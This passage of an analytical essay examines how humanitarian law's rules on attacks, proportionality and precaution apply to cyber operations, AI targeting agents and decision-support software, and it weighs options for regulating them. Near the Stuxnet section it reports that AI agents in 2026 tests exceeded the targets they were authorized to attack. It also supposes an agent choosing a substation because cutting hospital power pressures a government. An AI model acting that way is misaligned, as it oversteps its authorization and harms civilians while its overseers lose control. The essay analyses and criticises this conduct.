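The proportionality rule and most of the rules on precaution apply only to attacks, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offense or defense. Lawyers usually judge whether an operation is violent by its effects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but nonbinding 2017 study by experts whom NATO's cyber defense center invited, therefore defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

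The Tallinn Manual 2.0 records a disagreement among its experts about operations that stop something from working without breaking it. Most of them counted a loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical parts. On that view, a six-hour blackout at a hospital is an attack if engineers have to replace a burnt-out relay, but not if they only have to restart the system, even though the hospital loses power for just as long.

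Governments also disagree about what counts as an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states whose published positions mentioned the meaning of the term. Six took what the report calls a restrictive view, which requires physical harm. Twelve took an expansive view, under which a loss of function can count even without physical damage, and six had not settled the question. Israel holds the restrictive view, while France counts an operation as an attack if the targeted equipment no longer provides its service, even temporarily and reversibly.

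The restrictive view fits the ordinary meaning of "violence" and keeps minor disruption, such as an hour without a government website, out of the law on attacks. The Red Cross defends the expansive view by citing the context and purpose of the protocol, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page by NATO's CCDCOE. The best practical argument for this view is that modern life depends on systems that an enemy can switch off without damaging them.

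This dispute matters less in the case of the three hospitals, because both views treat the blackout as an attack if the deaths were reasonably foreseeable, whatever happens to the substation. CCDCOE notes that Denmark gives the example of an attack that disables a military air traffic control system when loss of life is foreseeable. Israel would likewise count a power cut at a military airfield as an attack if the cut was expected to make an aircraft crash.

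| Operation | Restrictive view | Expansive view |
|---|---|---|
| Malware overheats a transformer until it burns | Attack | Attack |
| A six-hour blackout, with hospital deaths reasonably expected | Attack | Attack |
| A six-hour blackout, with no deaths or damage expected | Not an attack | Attack, at least for states that count temporary loss of function |
| Deletion of a city's tax records, with no physical harm expected | Not an attack | Attack, if data count as an object |

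States have said even less about data. Biggio and Kastelic found eleven states that had addressed whether data are an object in law. Seven thought they are, two thought they are not, and two were undecided. Treating data as an object can also favor cyber operations. If an attacker can gain a similar advantage by bombing a data center or by deleting military files inside it, the duty to choose the target that puts civilians in less danger may require deleting the files.

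If an operation is not an attack, the commander still has a duty of constant care toward civilians. That duty is much less specific than the proportionality rule, so he has an incentive to avoid learning about the hospitals and then say he expected no deaths. The word "reasonably" limits this excuse because it refers to what he should have expected.

### Which later deaths a commander has to count

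The Tallinn Manual includes indirect effects in the proportionality test if the people who plan or approve an attack should expect them. One of its examples is disrupting satellite navigation, which can be expected to cause transport accidents until people switch to other aids. A patient's death on the third day of a blackout therefore counts as much as one in the first minute, provided that planners could have expected it.

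For the radar operation, planners can estimate how many patients depend on ventilators. They should also expect a week without power to stop water pumps and make some people ill from dirty water. They could hardly foresee that a man would die a month later in a quarrel that began in a queue for candles.

A death can be foreseeable even when someone else's mistake contributes to it. Suppose a commander plans a cyberattack that will cut power to hospitals, and knows that one backup generator in twenty fails. He cannot leave the resulting deaths out of his estimate of civilian harm, even if a generator fails because a hospital manager neglected it. He would have a stronger case for leaving deaths out if someone deliberately sabotaged a working generator to make the blackout look worse.

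The likelihood of a death is harder to judge because Article 57 sets no minimum probability for expected harm. Counting every remote possibility would make the test useless, but ignoring every death with a probability below 50% would leave out many that statistics can predict. The sensible method is to multiply the harm by its probability, as the coastal planner presumably did to forecast 30 and 180 deaths.

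Forecasting deaths from an operation does not require knowing who will die, but a prosecutor who charges someone with a particular death usually has to prove that the operation caused it, which can be very difficult.

### Two deaths after ransomware attacks

In September 2020, criminals attacked the University Hospital in Düsseldorf with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)* reports that the hospital could not admit a woman with an aortic aneurysm, so an ambulance took her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometers away, and she died shortly after arriving. News outlets reported the first death from ransomware, and prosecutors opened an inquiry into negligent homicide. Fortune (2020), which had also reported the story, published a correction two months later.

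Prosecutors would have had to prove that the hack made the patient die earlier, even if only by a few hours. Schneier (2020), in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, reports that they could not, because although the attack clearly lengthened her journey, nobody could show that the delay led to her death.

The evidence is firmer for the cyberattack of 3 June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. The trust that runs King's College Hospital investigated one patient's death and found that several factors had contributed, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

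The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). The BBC cites a trade journal's count of nearly 600 linked incidents, 170 of which affected patient care. One involved severe harm and 14 moderate harm.

Both attacks were criminal rather than military, although the group behind the second claimed a political motive. Military planners can still learn about hospitals from them. In London, the harm came through a laboratory that served many hospitals and clinics, so a planner who had considered only ventilators and generators would not have foreseen it.

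### Power cuts in Ukraine and Venezuela

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into the systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut the power in parts of the country. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours, according to UA.News' *From NotPetya to Aeroflot* (2026), which cites the US cybersecurity agency. Workers restored power by operating the equipment manually. It is well established that a cyberattack caused the outage, but the UA.News account does not link any death to it.

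RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026) cites reports that 26 people, including six children, died during Venezuela's 2019 blackout as hospitals struggled to run life-saving equipment. President Nicolás Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed decaying infrastructure, specifically a fire that destroyed transmission lines. The deaths are evidence of the harm a long blackout can do in hospitals, but not of a cyberattack.

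Caracas lost power again on 3 January 2026, during the US raid to capture Maduro. President Trump credited a certain expertise that the US has, which many reports took to mean a cyberattack. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) noted that the lights went off at once and only in certain areas. Several substations had power again within two hours, which a former Air Force cyber officer thought unlikely if US forces had bombed them.

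But pictures showed bullet holes and wrecked equipment at at least three substations, and experts quoted in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) said this damage alone could explain the outages. Some of them also thought outages of a couple of hours were consistent with a physical attack, while other experts drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The Pentagon had not confirmed a cyber cause. Airwars reported no civilian harm from the strikes on the substations, so the raid is not a documented case of deaths from a cyber operation.

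### Cyber operations in the Iran war and after

General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command were among the "first movers" against Iran in February. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that he credited them with disrupting communications and sensor networks. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, argues that such operations have only a short time to make a significant difference once a war begins. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* treats the disruption as Caine's claim. No public evidence appears to tie a civilian death to the disruption.

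On 1 November, an air raid alert app in Ukraine falsely warned people of a radiation hazard and street fighting in Kyiv. The Ukrainian Air Force reported outside interference, and Russia's emergencies ministry reported a similar attack on its own app the next night. UA.News found no reliable evidence connecting the two. False alerts could lead to deaths by causing panic, or later if people stop believing real alerts.

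Army Cyber Command uses AI agents for offensive work, but no public evidence appears to show that an agent chose the targets in Caracas or Iran. An assessor can use these cases to judge how cyber operations affect civilians, but not how well AI agents choose targets.

### Satellite navigation jamming near aircraft

Jamming drowns out the weak signals from navigation satellites, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Interference affects about 900 flights a day, according to a researcher quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). False signals can trigger an alarm that tells pilots to pull up when no mountain is near. The head of an international pilots' federation fears that pilots will stop trusting the alarm.

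Most of these flights land safely. Air traffic control saw no safety risk when around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost their signals for about twenty minutes in November 2026, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). A flight to the Romanian city of Bacău in December 2025 was more dangerous. The airliner was about four nautical miles to the side of its approach path when its terrain alarm sounded, and the crew broke off the landing. The airline mainly blamed spoofing but also listed fatigue and workload, according to Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* (2026). The authorities opened their own investigation.

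Four people died on 14 May 2026 when a small medical plane hit a mountain in New Mexico. The US military had been jamming GPS in the area as a test, and federal investigators found that the jamming disrupted the plane's navigation, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026). The investigators will not name the cause of the crash until their final report, due next year. The National's headline, *US military GPS jamming caused plane crash in New Mexico, report says* (2026), therefore goes beyond their findings.

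Their timeline also makes it harder to link the jamming to the crash. The plane's GPS was recording normally again by 12:07 a.m., eight minutes before the crash, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A medevac crew lost their navigation during a military signal test*, a secondhand summary. The crew then turned the wrong way, toward high ground, on a moonless night. The earlier confusion may have contributed, but the pilots had been warned about the jamming, and experts told Funk that the crew should have been able to land by other means.

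The jamming was a test on home territory, not an act against an enemy, so the law on attacks did not apply. But jamming in a war could cause a similar crash. Warnings and backup systems make an accident less likely on any one flight, but a commander who jams a busy region for months exposes thousands of flights to a small risk.

### From Stuxnet to an agent that chooses

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, is an early case of preset autonomy in a cyber operation. It damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, and CyberScoop describes it as a US-Israeli operation. The equipment was not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not count on controlling the malware from outside. They programmed it to look for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and sabotage only that. It spread to many other computers but did little damage there.

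Stuxnet worked much like an autonomous weapon that compares what it finds with a stored description of its target. People had chosen the target, and the narrow description limited the damage. NotPetya, malware released in Ukraine in 2017, had no comparable limit. It spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, at an estimated cost of $10 billion, according to UA.News.

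The agent in the radar operation is given an aim and chooses whether to attack the radars, their data links or their power supply. Stuxnet's designers made that kind of choice themselves. An officer who approves "substation 14, six hours" may not know that the agent had other options or that hospitals depend on the substation. An assessor also cannot assume that an agent kept to the approved target, because in 2026 tests AI agents went beyond the targets they were authorized to attack.

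### One power cut or fifty

In the example, each of the three hospitals has a generator with a 5 percent chance of failing during a power cut, and four patients die if it fails. One cut therefore causes 3 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.6 expected deaths, and fifty cuts cause 30. The table also gives the chance that at least one person dies, assuming the failures are independent.

| | One cut | Fifty cuts |
|---|---|---|
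| Expected generator failures | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| Expected deaths | 0.6 | 30 |
| Chance that at least one generator fails | About 14 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

A single cut will probably kill nobody. An officer who counted only deaths that were more likely than not could record "none expected" for each of fifty cuts, even if the fifty together killed about 30 people. The coastal planner's limit of five deaths per strike would also allow every cut.

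These figures are only as accurate as the estimated rate of generator failure. If the true rate is 2 percent, the expected toll from fifty power cuts is 12 deaths, and if it is 10 percent, the toll is 60. The rate may also change during the campaign, because hospitals may repair their generators after the first failure or run short of fuel after the tenth cut, so someone has to update the estimate after each raid.

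The law tests proportionality one attack at a time, and there is a good reason to judge each power cut separately. If the enemy gives the radars their own generators after ten of the fifty raids, the other forty cuts would achieve almost nothing and still be expected to cause 24 deaths. An officer judging each night's cut could notice this, while a commander looking at the whole campaign might still think 30 deaths acceptable for fifty successful raids.

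But only someone who looks at the whole campaign can decide whether the raids together are worth 30 lives. The commander made that choice when he ordered all fifty, and deaths were then practically certain. It is reasonable to count together everything one person authorizes for one purpose. Without some limit, the total could include every operation in the war. If the commander orders the raids one by one, he should keep a running total, because otherwise he could avoid the question by never making a plan.

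Judging the whole campaign can also favor the cyber operation. If bombing the radars would kill one civilian per raid on average, 50 raids would kill about 50 civilians, and the power cuts would be the better choice. Better still, the agent might be able to switch off only the line that feeds the radars. If finding that line takes two days and the raids can wait, the commander should give the agent that time.

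### Which objections still apply

The objection about loss of control applies to these operations, but the delay before people die gives humans a chance to intervene that they don't have with a bomb. Patients may survive for a while on batteries or with staff pumping air by hand, and an officer who learns that a generator has failed can turn the power back on. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop that a cyberattack is reversible, but that is true only if the agent has left the control system working. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 also damaged computers and disrupted communications. Humans would have real control over the radar operation only if someone watched the hospitals during each power cut and had the authority and means to end it.

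The most serious objection is that planners may not foresee the deaths. An agent that can find the radars' substation can probably also find out which hospitals use it, so it might foresee more than a human staff would. But someone has to ask for that information and show it to the approving officer. Some effects will also remain hard to predict. RUSI points out that a badly maintained grid like Venezuela's may be easier to break into, while the results are harder to limit. If a commander cannot tell how far a blackout will spread, that uncertainty is a reason to choose another method and does not justify leaving possible deaths out of the forecast.

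The dignity objection applies only weakly to the patients, as it does to other civilians whom nobody targeted. A person should still decide whether the radars are worth the risk to the patients, but this adds little to what the duty of precaution already requires.

The objection is much stronger if the plan works by making patients suffer. A commander who cuts power to hospitals to make a city surrender uses the patients as a means, and he also breaks the law. An agent could produce the same plan without anyone intending it. If it is ordered to put pressure on the enemy government, and in its simulations governments give in sooner when hospitals lose power, it may choose a substation because it supplies hospitals. The officer who approves the attack might believe it was meant to cut power to a radar, so an assessor needs the agent's log to find out why it chose the substation.

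## Choosing what new rules should regulate

A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover neither the agent that switched off the substation nor the planner that listed 3,600 coastal targets. The UN expert group has two years to develop an instrument on such weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that some policymakers and campaigners also want an international response to decision support systems, and they describe three options. States could add these systems to the weapons talks, open a separate process for them, or rely on general principles for military AI with no specific approach to these systems.

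Rules could also cover a system's whole life, from design to use, or place duties on people who make certain decisions, whatever tools they use. Neither option starts from a category of system. The table shows how the options apply to the coastal planner, the armed drones in the quarry and the agent that cut the power.

| What the rules regulate | Coastal planner | Quarry drones | Power-cut agent | How outsiders could check |
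|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons only | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Test weapons, or examine captured ones |
| Weapons and decision support | Covered | Covered | Covered only if states include cyber operations | Review the software and how the staff uses it |
| Decision support, in a separate process | Covered | Left to the weapon rules | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed rules |
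| Nothing specific | Existing law only | Existing law only | Existing law only | Investigate after harm |
| A system's whole life | Covered | Covered | Covered | Read design, test and purchase records |
| Decisions | Covered | Covered until launch | Covered | Read records of who approved what, and why |

### The case for a rule on weapons alone

A rule on weapons can be narrow enough that a defense ministry knows what it forbids. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants much the same. Both proposals build on more than a decade of talks. The UN expert group has reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

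States could still lose this progress. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. If the talks also covered software like Maven, which US forces already rely on, more governments would have a reason to object. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that decision support ranges from supply to battle management, so the weapons talks would have to pick out a small part of it or discuss all of it superficially.

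In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) conclude that debates and rules should name the particular system and its task, and that each application needs its own assessment. A rule on all "military AI" would cover every program they list, including ones that predict when aircraft need repairs, automate refueling in the air and search the Pentagon's policy documents. Each has its own faults. A maintenance program, for example, may learn little about the worst failures, because the data are often lost when an aircraft crashes. That fault could kill a crew, but a rule about human control over the use of force would not fix it.

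This is a strong argument against one rule for all military AI, but not against a rule for software that nominates targets, which they single out as especially risky. They also observe that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends more on the circumstances and limits of that use than on the system itself. Any rule based on categories of technology, including a rule on weapons, therefore looks incomplete.

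### Complying by adding an approver

The easiest way to comply with a weapon-centered rule may be to add a person who presses a key. Suppose a new treaty bans drones that find and attack people, and a state that has such drones changes their software so that none can fire until an officer confirms the target. The drones no longer meet the expert group's definition, because they can't attack without a human. At ten seconds per target, one officer could confirm 3,600 targets in ten hours.

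Davidovic calls this kind of nominal sign-off "little more than window-dressing" when an AI agent has done the work that led to the strike. She adds that it can distract governments from other ways of reducing the risk. A supporter of the weapon rule could answer that the officer might still refuse an obviously wrong target, and that the rule isn't meant to fix staff work. Both points are fair, and they justify keeping the rule but not relying on it alone.

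Compliance is also slightly easier to check for weapons than for planners. Investigators can sometimes recover a drone from a battlefield and find out whether it could fire without a command, but they can't recover a planner this way because it never leaves headquarters. However, a later software update could remove the officer's key from every drone in the fleet without changing how the drones look.

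### Extending the rules to decision support

States that want new rules to cover decision-support software have to say which kinds they mean. Wood and colleagues distinguish programs that process intelligence from programs that nominate targets. The first kind can do some of the analysis without replacing human judgment about whom to attack, while the second lets people hand that judgment over to the software.

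A rule could reasonably start at target nomination, but the line between a nomination and an alert is easy to blur. Palantir's MetaConstellation merges data from satellites, radar and other sources, and the company says it can alert users when conditions they set are met. If the condition is "a truck of this model near a known launch site", the alert amounts to a target nomination.

Additional Protocol I already requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. In *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (2024), Mei Ching Liu of the Singapore institute RSIS argues that states should extend these reviews to software used for targeting. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC thinks the duty already covers some of this software. It counts software built into a weapon platform as part of the means of warfare, and software that influences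 how forces use weapons as part of the method.

Reviews would catch some faults before anyone used the software. A reviewer of the coastal planner might have noticed that it copied limits from earlier operations. But Liu points out that forces can reprogram a targeting system to search for missing persons or organize aid deliveries. Presumably they can also turn search or aid software into a targeting system, so a review cannot establish how a staff will later use the software. Israel is not a party to the protocol, although it carries out reviews voluntarily, and the United States has not ratified it. Liu also wants states to require more openness from the companies that make such systems and the forces that use them.

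Some software may not need a new category. Fire Weaver, an Israeli system, sends target information to weapons in the field and picks the most suitable weapon within seconds. The Israeli military has implied that humans remain in the loop, but Liu thinks the design suggests that the system can engage targets by itself. If she is right, a rule on autonomous weapons would already cover Fire Weaver.

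### A separate process, or none

A separate process for decision support would leave the narrow scope of the weapons talks unchanged. It could take place in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), or in a new working group alongside the weapons talks. Blanchard and Bruun think it could address questions that the weapons talks have neglected, such as mass surveillance and human rights. Diplomats could also learn from the rules for AI in hospitals and policing.

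The main drawbacks of separate rules for decision support systems and weapons are delay and overlap. Negotiators would first have to agree on the subject of the negotiations, and they might then produce two sets of rules for the same machine. For example, the Patriot missile system would fall under the decision support rules when its crew fired manually and under the weapon rules in auto-fire mode. If one set were stricter, a crew would have a reason to choose the mode with the lighter rules.

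States could avoid these problems by taking no specific approach. They would agree on principles for all military AI and expect armed forces to apply them to planners too. Blanchard and Bruun value the flexibility but expect the results to stay general. For example, a principle that humans remain responsible would not have specified that the coastal commander should set a limit on total deaths.

### Regulating a system's whole life

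The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which emerged from the REAIM process, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. According to Davidovic, the commission says governance should cover the entire life of an AI system. It worries about the erosion of human judgment in decisions to use force, and considers it central to lawful and ethical use that people can judge right and wrong and stay responsible for what they do. Davidovic lists the usual stages as design and development, testing, purchase, fielding and use. Some experts add the political decisions before design and a review after use.

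This approach covers mistakes that no approving officer could correct. If press accounts of the Minab strike are accurate, an analyst's tool had no link to the target database, and some staff expected Maven to find errors that Palantir had not promised to find. A purchasing rule could require the buyer and the supplier to state in writing who checks the age of the data. A testing rule could require them to test the software together with the people who will use it, as Davidovic recommends.

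Inspectors would have plenty of documents to read, but even accurate documents can fail to reveal the problem. The coastal planner might have passed every test and then drawn up a plan that no tester had imagined. Its maker might also release a new version every month, so a certificate for last year's version would prove little about the current one. With duties spread over so many stages, each participant could assume that someone else would catch the error.

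### Limits on AI targeting and a ban on some agents

Article 36 wants a halt to AI target recommendations until states have agreed on rules. It wants those rules to keep AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and to let people refuse the use of their personal data, a right it wants companies to protect. It also wants states to trace how targets are generated and to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

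It argues for stopping now on the grounds that attacks have so far increased with little human evaluation, and that possible benefits for civilians should not outweigh harm people have already suffered. This is a serious reason for caution, although the evidence from Gaza and Iran is too incomplete to show how much of the harm the software caused. A halt would still allow programs that only warn of possible schools or remove doubtful targets, because they don't recommend anyone for attack.

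The term "primary basis" needs a test. An inspector could remove the AI system's score from a target file and ask whether the remaining evidence would justify the attack. If only a name remained, the AI was the primary basis. The right to refuse is harder to apply in war because combatants, such as missile crews, would refuse as well as civilians, and an enemy has little reason to honor a refusal. Duties on the companies that hold the data look more practical.

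Davidovic discusses a narrower ban on using language-model agents for data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management in the kill chain. She rejects it as unrealistic because armed forces already use such agents in some forms and many industries use them for similar work. Banks, for instance, combine transactions, locations and credit records to detect fraud. She still thinks it is worth asking whether an ideal world would ban them, since the answer could affect how strictly to regulate them in practice.

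The difficulty of checking compliance is probably a better reason to doubt the ban than the number of agents already in use. Wide use alone does not make a ban hopeless, since many states agreed in 1997 to ban antipersonnel mines that their own armies held. But soldiers can count and destroy mines, whereas an agent may run on the same servers as an office program.

Davidovic wants better testing, stronger technical safeguards and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, rather than a ban. Those limits should depend on what the judgment is for. She also warns against centering safety plans on human judgment where it can have no real effect. A duty on decisions therefore has to require more than a person pressing a key.

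### Duties on decisions

Article 57 already places duties on planners and commanders, but words like "feasible" leave much open. New clauses could be more exact:

1. Nobody may approve a target unless the file contains recent evidence that did not come from the system that nominated it, and the approver has written down why the target is lawful.
2. A headquarters may not approve more targets in a day than its reviewers can properly check, and it must measure that number in tests beforehand.
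3. Before each operation, a named commander must sign the highest number of expected civilian deaths he will accept, per strike and in total, and the least evidence that can put a person on the list.
4. The people who assess a target may not also operate the weapon, and no single program may do both jobs.
5. The headquarters must keep the data, software version, settings and approvals behind every strike, and let someone outside the chain of command review them.

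A government could put these clauses into its own targeting orders without waiting for consensus in Geneva. They would not replace a rule on weapons, because nobody makes decisions once the quarry drones have taken off. They would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a missile in flight or troops under fire. Commanders could abuse this exception by calling every target urgent, so reviewers should count how often commanders use it.

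Meeting the evidence requirement takes time. If finding and reading independent evidence took ten minutes per target, the larger coastal plan would need 600 hours of work, but the twelve officers had 360 hours between them. The smaller plan would need 100. Some real launchers would escape during the checks. A staff could evade the requirement by counting two reports from the same sensor as independent, or by letting the planner write the officer's reasons. Records of where each report came from would reveal the double counting, and interviews might reveal that the planner wrote the reasons.

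A limit on tempo would have stopped the larger plan too. If tests showed that reviewers needed 36 minutes per target, the coastal team could approve 200 targets a day, or 600 in three days. An enemy without such a limit could attack faster, and people the operation was meant to protect might die as a result. A headquarters could evade the limit by adding untrained reviewers or by listing a whole street as one target. Defining the limit by how many planted errors the reviewers catch would help, because adding reviewers who catch none would not raise it.

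Signed limits on civilian harm would have forced the coastal commander to notice the inherited figure of five deaths per strike. But staff may treat a signed number as an allowance to use up, and commanders who fear prosecution may sign a number so high that it never restricts them. A commander could also split a plan with 180 expected deaths into six orders with 30 each, or adopt a forecasting method that predicts fewer deaths. Reviewers should therefore add up all the orders that serve one purpose and compare forecast deaths with actual deaths.

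Separating assessment from firing follows existing practice. In the targeting cycle Liu describes, a firewall separates the staff who assess legal limits and expected civilian harm from the crews who fire. She thinks Fire Weaver's design removes it. The separation slows attacks on moving targets. It also achieves little if both groups read the same recommendation, so the assessors need their own access to the evidence.

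Records make it possible to check whether the other four duties were met. Blanchard and Bruun list audit trails among the measures from the debate on autonomous weapons that would also suit decision-support systems. But complete logs are a security risk, because an enemy who stole them could learn which sources had revealed targets. Officers might also hold awkward discussions by telephone to keep them out of the logs. The easiest way to evade a clause on records is to keep good records but withhold them from everyone outside, as the unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike suggests. The clause should therefore require a reviewer who has security clearance and does not answer to the commander, and set a date by which the government must publish at least a summary.
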